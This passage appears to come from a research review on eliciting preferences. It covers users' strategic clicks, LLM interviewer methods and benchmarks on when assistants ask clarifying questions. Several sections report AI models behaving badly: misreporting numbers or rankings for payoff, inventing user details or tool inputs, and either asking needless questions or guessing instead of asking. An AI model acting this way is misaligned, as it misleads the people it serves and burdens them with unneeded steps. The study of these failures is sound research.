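Clicks are also a kind of answer, and a person may click on something to influence what a program shows her next. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart any song. The player chose songs at random regardless of what people did, so any difference between groups had to come from what people believed.

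The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. A third group received no such information.

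People who heard about likes and dislikes used those buttons 11.7 times on average in the second session, compared with 6.4 times for those who heard about listening time. The group given no information was in between, about three clicks from each of the others, which suggests that people already assumed likes had some influence.

The prospect of personal recommendations also changed behaviour. People who expected them gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and clicked on the player's other controls 6.9 more times. The instructions never mentioned those other controls, so people who clicked on them more were probably not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

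The evidence on listening time is weaker. People who were told that it mattered varied it somewhat more from song to song, as they would if they were sending a signal, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

None of these figures measures how often people lied. Someone who learns that likes matter may press the button more often, but only for songs she enjoys. The researchers did not know what people thought of each song, so they could not tell extra honest clicks from false ones.

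Their survey does contain examples of false clicks. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a like to get more punk music, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they didn't want too many similar ones. Some used private browsing or kept several accounts.

About 47% of the survey answers described adapting behaviour to influence an algorithm in daily life, 28% did not, and 25% were unclear. These shares are rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten runs, and the 47% is an average with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of such behaviour, which may have prompted some people to report it.

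### Do users behave strategically?

Three Google researchers, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), take a different view in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, based on judgement rather than measurement. They expect most users to choose what they like best, and think that users' strategic behaviour, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited". They expect more of it from sellers and content creators, who compete for an audience.

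Part of the disagreement is about what the word "strategic" means. Cen and colleagues call a user strategic if she adapts her behaviour to how she thinks it will affect later recommendations. Boutilier and colleagues call this ordinary planning if she believes the system follows a fixed policy or is trying to serve her. Their example is a listener who picks a song she doesn't prefer so that the system will recommend more by the same artist.

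| Behaviour | Strategic for Cen and colleagues? | Strategic for Boutilier and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Likes more of the songs she enjoys, because she has heard that likes count | Yes | No |
| Likes a song she hates, to get more punk from a service she trusts | Yes | No |
| Hides her taste from a service that she thinks is pushing its own content | Yes | Probably |

In the first case, the punk fan's answers are true, so they are not strategic in this report's sense. In the second and third, her answers are false, even though she is trying to help the program.

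To settle the rest, researchers could ask people for a private opinion of each song that wouldn't affect later recommendations, and compare it with their clicks. They could also ask whom people think the program serves. If most false clicks were attempts to guide a program that people trusted, then users would be adapting, as Cen and colleagues argue, but few would be working against the system, as Boutilier and colleagues argue.

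The distinction matters less when a program treats every click as a direct sign of what the user likes. Cen and colleagues describe a platform that gets more likes after changing its algorithm and concludes that users are happier. Users may instead be pressing "like" more often to correct recommendations that have got worse.

### What changes with AI assistants

There is little direct evidence on whether people misreport their preferences to AI assistants. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) studied a related problem, how well people convey their preferences to an AI agent. People conveyed them better by making choices than by writing instructions, and as few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as a written prompt, mainly because people had trouble putting their preferences into words. An instruction can therefore differ from what a person wants even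 when the person is being honest.

The main reason to expect strategic answers is people's incentives, which vary with how an assistant works. An assistant with a lasting memory gives people some of the same reasons to adapt their behavior as a music service does. The student may avoid asking about a friend's debts because she doesn't want the assistant to treat her as short of money. But she can also say that the question is for a friend, or ask the assistant not to remember it. The punk fan could only like or dislike the Blink-182 song, whereas a user of an assistant can say "more punk, but not this song". Boutilier and colleagues expect such two-way communication to increase trust and reduce attempts to manipulate the system. This will work only if the assistant follows such instructions and people can see that it does.

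An assistant that earns a commission from landlords is more like the letting agent. If it earns more from higher rents, the student has reason to understate her limit. She still has that reason if the assistant says it is on her side but she cannot check. A flat fee for each letting would remove the assistant's direct reward for steering her towards a higher rent.

When an agent bargains for her, she should tell it the truth, and it should keep what she says from the landlord. If she suspects it will reveal her limit of 700 francs, she may tell it 650. If the landlord then refuses to go below 680, the agent will walk away from a flat she would have been glad to take.

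A shared assistant can make people exaggerate their preferences even when it treats everyone fairly. Suppose three flatmates have rent weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and the assistant chooses a flat using the average, about 0.27. It recommends flat o6, but the student, whose weight is 0.4, prefers o4. If she reports 0.6 instead, the average rises to 0.33 and the assistant recommends o4.

The assistant could use the middle weight, 0.3, instead of the average. It would then choose o4, and none of the three could get a flat they like better by lying. The flatmate with a weight of 0.1 would prefer o6, but reporting 0 would leave the middle weight unchanged. But the middle weight doesn't depend on how far the others are from it, so someone who cares a great deal about living close by has no more influence than someone who cares slightly. This method also works only if preferences fit on a single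 scale, and those of three people planning a holiday may not.

### When the model misreports

Several experiments test whether language models misreport when there is an incentive to. These experiments matter when an assistant advises someone or answers on their behalf, but they are not evidence about what people tell assistants.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the role of a biased adviser. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message about it to a receiver who wanted to guess it. The model's payoff was highest if the guess was too high by a set amount, between 0.01 and 0.12. In theory, a receiver who knows about this bias will not trust an exact figure, so the adviser can credibly communicate only a rough range.

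The models mostly stated the true number plus their own bias. Telling them to maximise their payoff, rather than stressing honesty, made almost no difference. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number, but a student can't do this if she doesn't know how much her assistant earns from each flat.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested LLM agents that submitted rankings in matching procedures, including the Boston mechanism. Agents that misreported their rankings under that mechanism got more desirable matches than they would have if everyone had been truthful. Under EADA, another procedure in which lying can help, few agents gained by it. This comparison was exploratory and not part of the experiment's original plan. A student who uses such an agent to apply for rooms could therefore unintentionally submit a false ranking, even if she told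 the agent exactly what she wants.

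## Language models as interviewers, from 2023

Most of the programs described so far could ask only about attributes that someone had chosen in advance. A language model doesn't need such a list, so it can ask the student about street noise or anything else, and it can interpret an answer like "I sleep badly, so nothing on a main road". But a model that simply continues the conversation doesn't keep an explicit estimate of what she wants or have a rule for choosing the next question. Much of the research since 2023 has been on ways to add both.

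### Generative active task elicitation

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people about their preferences, a method they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). They gave the model a short description of the topic and the conversation so far, and told it to ask whatever would reveal the most. They tried three styles: yes-or-no questions, open-ended questions, and invented examples for the person to judge, such as an article they might want to read.

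The study had 388 participants and three topics: which online articles people want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Some participants answered GPT-4's questions for five minutes, while others spent up to five minutes writing a description of their preferences. Everyone then judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 read what each person had written and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers measured the improvement minute by minute, so a method did better if its predictions improved early.

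Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written descriptions on all three topics, although the study was too small to rule out chance for the bread question. Across all three styles, the interviews did better in seven of ten comparisons. People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and found yes-or-no questions and examples easier. For articles, two other groups labelled real articles from a collection, and open-ended questions led to significantly better predictions than either group's labels.

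People who wrote descriptions left things out without realising it. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well they had covered their taste in articles at 5.3 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. This fits Bond and colleagues' finding that people overlook many of their own objectives. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the descriptions than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

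### Keeping an estimate outside the model

GPT-4 was an uneven interviewer when it chose its own questions. In a follow-up study, one participant complained that it kept asking the same question, and another that it seemed to have "its own 'agenda'". *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) therefore used an older kind of program to choose the questions and GPT-4 mainly to phrase them.

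Their system, OPEN, starts by asking GPT-4 for ten features of news articles that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science. It represents the reader's preferences as many candidate sets of weights on these features. Each question compares two options, each with two of the ten features, so there are 45 possible options and 990 possible pairs. OPEN picks the pair whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. GPT-4 turns that pair into an ordinary question with example articles, and OPEN uses the reader's answer to update the probabilities of the candidate sets.

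About 40 people tried each version for five minutes, and the researchers then predicted their choice in each of 15 pairs of New York Times articles. The system learned more from OPEN's pairs than from pairs that GPT-4 chose alone. Given the same answers, OPEN's weights also predicted choices better than GPT-4 did. The predictions were much worse when people saw the bare list of features instead of GPT-4's question, and one person reported being "thoroughly confused".

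However, OPEN could not use free text. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than pairs of either kind. The ten features also stayed fixed, so if GPT-4 left out something a reader cared about, OPEN's questions would never cover it.

*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) describes PEBOL, a program that avoids a feature list by estimating how much the user likes each item. PEBOL gives every item two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1, and uses α/(α + β) as its estimate. In each turn, it picks an item that could be among the user's favourites, for example by Thompson sampling, and a language model turns one feature from the item's description into a yes-or-no question. For each item, a second model then estimates the probability w that the description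 fits the user's answer, and PEBOL adds w to the item's α and 1 − w to its β.

If the student says she wants to be close to campus, the second model might give o4 a w of 0.9 and o2 a w of 0.2. The estimate for o4 then rises from 0.50 to 0.63, and the estimate for o2 falls to 0.40.

In simulations with 100 items, a method scored 1 if it ranked the user's favourite first, 1/2 if it ranked it second, and so on down to tenth place. After ten questions about restaurants, PEBOL averaged 0.27. GPT-3.5, the language model PEBOL used, averaged 0.12 on its own, and the newer Gemini Pro averaged 0.17. For recipes, PEBOL only narrowly beat Gemini Pro, by 0.17 to 0.16. PEBOL kept a list of features it had already asked about so that it wouldn't repeat questions, and when the researchers removed the list, its restaurant score fell to 0.16.

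### One cycle of GUIDE

In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) built on OPEN to make a program that accepts free text and can add attributes during the conversation. They tested it on investment portfolios, but the flats example shows how it works.

GUIDE represents the student by 200 candidate utility functions. Each has its own weights for rent, distance and so on, and a probability that rises when the candidate fits her answers. For at least the first two turns, GUIDE only looks for attributes that matter to her. After that, it repeats this cycle:

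1. Each type of question puts forward its best candidates. One type compares two options, another asks which of two attributes matters more, and a third asks about rules, such as whether a limit of 700 francs is absolute.
2. GUIDE calculates how much each question should reduce its uncertainty about the ranking of the options. It picks the best one, after marking down types of question that have recently taught it little.
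3. A language model puts the winning question into words.
4. GUIDE adjusts the probabilities of the 200 candidates in light of the answer.
5. It looks for attributes it may have missed and checks whether it can stop.

In step 2, GUIDE measures uncertainty by the entropy of the ranking:

H = −Σ P(σ) log P(σ)

Here σ is a possible ranking of all the options, and P(σ) is the total probability of the candidates that produce it. If every rent weight is equally likely, the three flats o1, o4 and o6 have four possible rankings, with an entropy of 1.54 bits. The table is for a student who never answers wrongly.

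| Question | Expected fall in entropy (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| o1 or o4? | **0.99** | 0.099 |
| o1 or o6? | 0.97 | **0.100** |
| o4 or o6? | 0.86 | 0.092 |

The two measures favour different questions, but with three flats the difference is tiny. It could be larger with 75 portfolios, because a question can reduce entropy by settling the order of options the user would never choose.

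In step 4, GUIDE allows for mistakes, especially between options that are almost equally good. For example, two candidates might be equally probable, one with a rent weight of 0.2 and the other with 0.6. GUIDE assumes that a student with the first weight would choose o1 over o4 39% of the time, and one with the second weight 57% of the time. If the student chooses o1, the probabilities of the two candidates shift only from 50% each to 41% and 59%, so one careless click has little effect.

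She can also type "I sleep badly, so nothing on a main road". A language model scores how strongly and in which direction this bears on each existing attribute, and GUIDE converts the scores into a limited adjustment of the same 200 probabilities. The model also detects that no attribute covers noise, which can lead to a new one. GUIDE accepts a new attribute only if the data on the options can measure it, the existing attributes do not already cover it, and its components do not pull in opposite directions. GUIDE can add quietness if the listings give the distance to the nearest main road, but has to leave it out if they contain nothing related to noise, however much she cares about it.

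GUIDE stops when the entropy has stayed low for several cycles and the recommendation has survived a few further comparisons designed to overturn it.

### Results with simulated investors

Before any conversation, GUIDE searches a survey of American investors for patterns, such as a link between owning cryptocurrency and tolerating risk. A developer can accept, edit or reject each pattern, and GUIDE uses the approved ones to set its starting estimates for a new user.

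In the test, Claude Sonnet 5 played five types of investor with hidden preferences, and every method chose from the same 75 portfolios. Tiwari and colleagues ran each type 50 times and measured regret compared with the best portfolio, which the table shows as averages. The basic version of GUIDE asks only for comparisons between two portfolios and doesn't use survey data or search for new attributes. The "comparisons only" version adds both but still asks only for comparisons.

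| Turn | OPEN | PEBOL | GUIDE, basic | GUIDE, comparisons only | GUIDE, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.442 | 0.279 | **0.278** |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.499 | 0.269 | 0.082 | **0.071** |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.233 | 0.042 | **0.038** |
| 8 | 0.519 | 0.400 | 0.111 | **0.025** | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.392 | 0.077 | **0.026** | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.077 | **0.027** | 0.081 |

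The full version was far ahead of OPEN and PEBOL after five turns, but its regret then more than doubled. By turn 15 its regret was slightly higher than the basic version's and three times that of the version that asked only for comparisons. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to competition between question types, because a type that GUIDE has not used for a while can look informative and then disturb an estimate that was already good. They recommend the full system when the number of questions must be kept low, and a simpler set of question types for longer interviews. They also ran every method for 15 turns, whereas in normal use GUIDE would stop once it reached a plateau.

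They credit the early lead to the combination of the survey data and the search for attributes. The search seems to have been essential, because a version with the survey data but no search started at 0.444, no better than the basic version. They did not test the search without the survey data.

The comparison with earlier methods may overstate GUIDE's advantage, because GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7 for its language tasks while OPEN and PEBOL used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The simulated investors' preferences also had the additive form that GUIDE assumes. GUIDE's advantage over current language models interviewing on their own was less clear. It reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five investors and was competitive for the other three.

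Real investors may answer less consistently than simulated ones, for reasons given in earlier sections. Li and colleagues compared simulated participants with real ones and found that the simulations predicted fairly well which methods worked best for articles and email addresses, but not for moral questions. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

### Learning from other users first

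An assistant that knows which preferences tend to go together can also use a new user's answers to infer preferences it has not asked about. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this to how an assistant words its responses. For example, a physical therapist and a patient who both ask about back pain need different explanations, but neither is likely to say so.

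The program CAPE first learns from other users' complete profiles. A profile records which criteria, such as a conversational tone or formal definitions, a person cares about in a given task, and what they want for each. The main version of CAPE uses linear regression to learn how the criteria are related, and another version sorts people into types.

The version with types is easier to follow. Suppose half of all users are casual and half are formal, and that 80% of casual users want a conversational tone but only 10% of formal ones do. If a new user says she does not want one, Bayes' rule gives

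Pr(formal | "no") = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

CAPE can now predict, without asking, that she would like formal definitions. It next asks about either the criterion whose prediction is least certain or the one that should reveal most about her preferences as a whole. After five questions it predicts her full profile, which GPT-4.1 uses to write the answer.

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE with simulated users who cared about only two to four criteria each, on average. In the table, a generic answer scores 0 and an answer written with full knowledge of the user's profile scores 100.

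| Method | Medicine | Maths | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| CollabLLM | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average user's profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | **77.4** | **80.1** | **87.3** | **78.2** | **80.8** |

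The first three methods used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. CollabLLM, from 2025, is a version trained to be a good conversation partner in general. The reinforcement learning version learned by trial and error to ask questions that led to better final answers.

Most of CAPE's advantage over a prompted model came from data on what other people want. Using the average profile without asking anything scored 75.5, so five questions added only about five points. Five well-chosen questions did as well as six random ones. An assistant with good data on its users might therefore need to ask very little, though the average profile will suit unusual users badly.

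The model trained by reinforcement learning did worse on average than asking no questions. On the maths problems, it asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers. Bose and colleagues explain that its reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not indicate which questions had helped. These comparisons used a small model, so they do not show how well a leading model from 2026 would do with a good prompt.

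CAPE returns to a fixed list of attributes, with 15 criteria for each task, and cannot ask about anything else. Bose and colleagues name free-form questions and the automatic discovery of new criteria as the next steps.

### Training the model to ask

Training does not have to start from a list of criteria, but it does need a reward for useful questions or conversations. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, had a small model, Mistral 7B, question another model that played an invented person. GPT-4 read the person's description and wrote an ideal response to each request. The reward for a conversation was

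log p(g | t, s)

where g is the ideal response, t is the request, s is the conversation, and p is the probability that the original model gives to the ideal response. A good conversation makes the ideal response easier to predict. For each person and request, the researchers simulated ten conversations of up to three questions, trained the model on the best one, and then repeated the process.

After two rounds, GPT-4 chose the trained model's responses over the original model's 72% of the time. This figure may partly reflect GPT-4's biases, since it had also written the ideal responses. When other models simulated the people, the best results were 65% and 62%.

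When the researchers trained the model only on questions, it lost the ability to respond and kept asking more. Training it on GPT-4's ideal responses led it to make up details about users, because those responses drew on facts that had never come up in the conversation. The researchers succeeded when they trained the model on its own responses as well as its questions.

A single reward for a whole conversation does not show which question helped. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, rewarded each question separately in the game Twenty Questions, where a player has to guess a secret word. If bₜ is the probability that the model gives to the right word after question t, the question earns a reward based on

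log(bₜ / bₜ₋₁)

The model gets a reward of log 4, or 1.39, for a question that raises the probability from 1% to 4%. The reward is 0.69 for a question that raises the probability from 4% to 8%, and zero for one that lowers it. The model also gets a reward for guessing the word and a penalty for using extra turns.

A model with 4 billion parameters won 33.7% of games after this training, compared with 24.4% after training without the reward for each question. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than a hundred times larger, won 14.4%. The trained model also asked fewer questions and repeated itself less, and the training improved results on customer service and personalisation tasks. However, unlike the secret word, a person's preferences may not be fixed from the start.

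*RPS* (2026) also rewards progress in each round, measured by how much more accurate the model's picture of the user becomes. This reward is scaled so that it does not fade when little is left to learn. The model learns which of several prompts to use to generate its next question.

The best evidence from real users comes from M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, who trained an assistant to ask questions before generating an image. They took detailed image descriptions, hid some of the details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant could recover the hidden details by questioning a simulated user, who sometimes ran out of patience. Its reward was the share of the hidden details that it recovered, which can be weighted by importance:

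recovered utility = (total weight of recovered details) / (total weight of hidden details)

Suppose the request leaves out a red car (weight 1), a cat (weight 0.5) and a cloudy sky (weight 0.5). An assistant that finds out only about the car recovers half of the utility.

The researchers then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people used the assistants in 456 sessions. People wrote their own requests and decided when to stop. They matched a reference image significantly better with the trained assistant than with the untrained one, and did so with fewer questions and in less time. But the reference image gave people a definite target, as the products did in Zou and colleagues' shopping test.

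These results are compatible with those of Bose and colleagues, although the two papers' findings on reinforcement learning seem to conflict. In both papers, training the model worked much better than leaving it unchanged. Bose and colleagues found that a statistical model did better still, but it needed a fixed list of criteria and many complete profiles, and neither exists for every possible image.

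Training against simulated users can also teach a model to invent earlier statements by the user. This happened when Bose and colleagues used a simulated user that elaborated on each answer and accepted the inventions. M R and colleagues told their simulated user to answer only what the assistant asked and to avoid answers the image description did not clearly support.

### Choosing between the approaches

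The numbers of questions in this table come from different tasks, so they show only roughly how much each method asks of people.

| Approach | Length of the interview in tests | Can it pick up a concern nobody listed? | What can someone inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | 5 minutes | Yes | The conversation |
| OPEN | 5 minutes | No, the ten features are fixed | A weight for each feature |
| PEBOL | 10 questions | Only if an item's description mentions it | A score for each item |
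| GUIDE | 15 turns, with the best results after about 5 | Only if the data can measure it | Weights, rules and a record of answers |
| CAPE | 5 questions | No, the criteria are fixed | The predicted profile |
| STaR-GATE | Up to 3 questions | Yes | The conversation |

The methods that need the least from each new user tend to need more preparation. CAPE needs complete profiles of other people, and STaR-GATE needed 25,500 combinations of a request, a person and an ideal response. GATE needs only a prompt, so a developer can use it for a task that nobody has studied.

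An open conversation is the easiest way to learn about an unlisted concern. But if the student mentions noise and the listings contain nothing about it, a language model may still recommend a flat and say that it is quiet. GUIDE prevents this by requiring that the data measure each attribute, but it then leaves the concern out. It would be more useful to tell her that the listings don't cover noise, so she can ask about it at the viewing.

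Explicit weights let a user notice and correct some mistakes. If a program shows the student that it has given furniture a high weight, she can tell it that she already has furniture. A transcript shows what she said but not how much importance the model gave it. But a weight can look more exact than it is. In GUIDE, a language model decides how strongly her remark about sleep counts, and any misjudgment becomes part of the weights. Tiwari and colleagues present GUIDE's inspection tools mainly as an aid to developers, who can compare the weights with the user's true preferences only when the user is simulated. When the user is a real student, only she can say whether the weights look right, and she may find that as hard as giving weights in the first place.

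## How often an AI assistant should ask, and what asking does to users

A language model can generate a question about almost any request, so an assistant built on one needs a rule for when not to ask. It can use the same test as adaptive questionnaires and ask only if the possible answers would lead to different actions.

Sometimes asking another question can't help because no option meets the user's requirements. If the student wants to pay at most 500 francs and live within ten minutes of the university, none of the seven flats qualifies, whatever else she prefers. The assistant should tell her so and suggest a change, such as raising her limit to 600 francs for o4 or accepting a 17-minute journey for o1.

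### Asking when it is time to act

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, built a benchmark around this test. Its tasks involve allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing an apartment for a group and matching two sets of participants. The model can act, ask about a missing preference or objective, or "relax" the request by proposing the cheapest permitted change to its constraints. When preferences are incomplete, the right response depends on which actions are acceptable in every possible case:

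R = Γ(p₁) ∩ Γ(p₂) ∩ …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the complete sets of preferences that fit what the model knows, and Γ(p) is the set of acceptable actions if p is the true one. If R contains any action, the model should take it. If every set of preferences has an acceptable action but no action is acceptable under all of them, the model should ask. The rule ignores the effort of answering, so it also calls for questions whose answers make little difference.

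The 4,320 tasks form matched pairs with the same kind of difficulty, but only one task in each pair requires a question or a change. For example, a group member may not have said which of two apartments she prefers. In one task the same apartment wins whatever she answers, while in the other her answer determines which apartment wins. A model that asks whenever something is missing will therefore get half of these tasks wrong.

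| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 93% | 87% |
| Errors | 321 | 551 |
| Errors where the model should have acted | 303 | 468 |
| Errors where it should have asked or relaxed | 18 | 83 |

Half of the tasks called for action. GPT-6 Astra therefore intervened needlessly in 14% of the cases where it should have acted, and went wrong in under 1% of the cases that needed a question or a change. If only 100 in 1,000 real requests needed a question or a change, then at the same error rates the model would intervene correctly about 99 times and needlessly about 126 times, so most of its interventions would be unnecessary.

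Many of the errors depended on how the prompt described the response. Li, Lin and colleagues retested three models on half of the tasks, using a prompt that spelled out the required fields. In another version of the prompt, they also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference.

| Correct decisions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
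| Original prompt | 92.6% | 85.7% | 92.1% |
| Response format spelled out | 94.6% | 90.6% | 95.8% |
| Format and evidence | 97.6% | 94.2% | 97.0% |

Together, the two additions removed roughly three-fifths or more of each model's errors. Evidence may have helped because a model that has to write down the best action in each case is in effect carrying out the test. Once the format was clear, reminding the models that they could ask or relax helped only slightly.

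The format mattered even more for the content of the responses. With the original prompt, 51% of GPT-6 Astra's responses had both the right decision and acceptable content, compared with 94% once the format was clear. Part of this gap arose because the original prompt did not consistently describe the format that the scoring program required.

### Guessing when it is time to ask

Other studies find that models ask too rarely. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised most of the ambiguous ones, but also flagged many clear ones. When simply given the questions, the models typically answered more than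 95% of the time. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask questions even less often. Su and Cardie suggest, without having tested it, that models learn not to express uncertainty because training rewards answers that people rate as helpful.

Guessing is riskier when the model can act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises earlier work in which agents made up missing details for their tools instead of asking. It also cites a test in which ten models asked too little, and the problem grew worse as the conversation went on.

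In *EA-Bench*, Xu, Wan and Zhao (2026) gave nine models office tasks that they had altered by hiding facts, adding distractions or introducing contradictions. On the easier tasks with such flaws, 22.7% of the successful results relied on information the agent had not properly obtained. A test that checks only the final result would count these as successes. On the harder tasks, eight of the nine models averaged no requests for information. Some of those tasks needed no question, and most models did badly on them even with complete instructions, so asking alone would not have been enough.

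Software development provides larger examples, because people seldom write down everything a program must do. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) covers 163 real tasks in existing software and finds that the requests left an average of 4.53 important requirements per task implicit.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much questions help. The researchers adapted 100 jobs from the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent could question a simulated client without limit, then had to write the software without further help. For two models, the researchers also tested the agent with no chance to ask questions and, separately, with the complete requirements from the start. The table shows the number of jobs for which the software passed every test.

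| Model | No questions | With questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions helped a lot, but it recovered only part of what the initial request had left out. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, passed 67% with questions. Every agent was instructed to clarify important details, so the results measure how well the models question a client when told to, not whether they would do so unprompted. Real clients may also be less helpful than the simulated one, which knew all the requirements and had its replies checked by another model.

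*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, tests whether agents decide to ask. Its software and database tasks contain gaps and contradictions that appear only as the agent works. Every leading model tested achieved only a fraction of what it could do with full information. Some were confident in wrong assumptions, some noticed that they were uncertain but still made errors, and others asked broad, imprecise questions. Training a smaller model improved both its questions and its results, so the problem can be reduced.

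### Why models can do both

A model needs two separate skills to decide when to ask: noticing that information is missing and judging whether it matters. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* makes the first easier by listing asking among the permitted responses, so it mostly exposes failures of the second. Ordinary requests don't include such a list. If a student asks for a flat near the university without giving a budget, a model can assume one without ever considering whether to ask.

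Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, changed the prompt to test this more directly. They asked four models questions about people's preferences, including some questions that could not be answered from the information given. In free-form answers, the models often made unstated assumptions. For example, when comparing two bundles of items, they nearly always preferred the one with the single best item, even if the other contained 20 items. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped on some tasks. On one task, it helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise unanswerable questions but led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option even when the answer followed from the information given.

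A general instruction to ask more questions can therefore turn a model that asks too little into one that asks too much. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) studied models that usually committed to one reading of an unclear request. When told to clarify, these models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. To fix this, they train the model with separate rewards for deciding when to ask and for asking something useful.

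The same test can also show both faults, asking too rarely and asking needless questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) examines agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. These users omitted requirements mostly in tasks where they wanted information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Across the whole benchmark, the models asked 609 questions in total, of which only 24% concerned a requirement the user had omitted. Another 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

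Some of the questions about stated requirements may have been reasonable. When a user wanted to review an action before it happened, agents asked in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm. But a well-aimed question did not guarantee a good result. On information tasks, agents asked about an omitted requirement 33 times and then met it in only 10 of those cases.

### People check less after answering questions

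Asking can also change how carefully people read the answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people, who each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as renting an apartment or buying earbuds. Half answered two clarifying questions before each response, and the other half received the response directly.

Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with an open preference. In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves. The assistant asked about the preference in two of the three parts.

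The researchers had prepared all the responses in advance, at about 200 words each. Each person saw three responses, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For instance, a response might suggest a lock that someone could install herself, as she wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the error by checking the response against them.

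People who had answered questions reviewed each response for 55 seconds on average, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They were also quicker to decide whether to change it. The difference in review time remained among responses without errors, so time spent dealing with mistakes does not fully explain it.

| Responses accepted unchanged | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 46% | 60% |
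| Met every requirement | 61% | 76% |
| Broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |
| Broke one in a part the assistant had asked about | | 60% |
| Broke one in the part it had not asked about | | 43% |

In the experiment, people were least likely to point out an error when it was next to a question. They named the error in their follow-up request for 23% of those responses, compared with 37% when the error was elsewhere. If an assistant asks the student whether she wants a studio or a room, and then recommends a studio above her rent limit, she may see that it followed her answer and overlook the price.

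People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt that it understood their needs better. They also felt less need to double-check its plans, although they did not report more trust in it. A satisfaction survey would have shown the improvement but not that people felt less need to check.

The experiment cannot show that asking itself caused these effects, because the responses also suited people better after questions. The assistant followed their stated preferences in two parts out of three, whereas without questions it chose between the options at random. Some people in the group without questions therefore had good reason to reject a response that met every requirement. People requested a change based on personal preference for 11% of responses after questions, compared with 19% without, which probably accounts for part of the rise in acceptance.

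The comparison between the two kinds of error has the same problem. A part the assistant had asked about always matched the person's preference, while the remaining part matched only by chance. Zheng and colleagues think both the questions and the better fit contributed. People may also have read faster because the questions had already introduced the options. A further experiment could have people state the same preferences in their original request, so that the responses fit equally well without the assistant asking.

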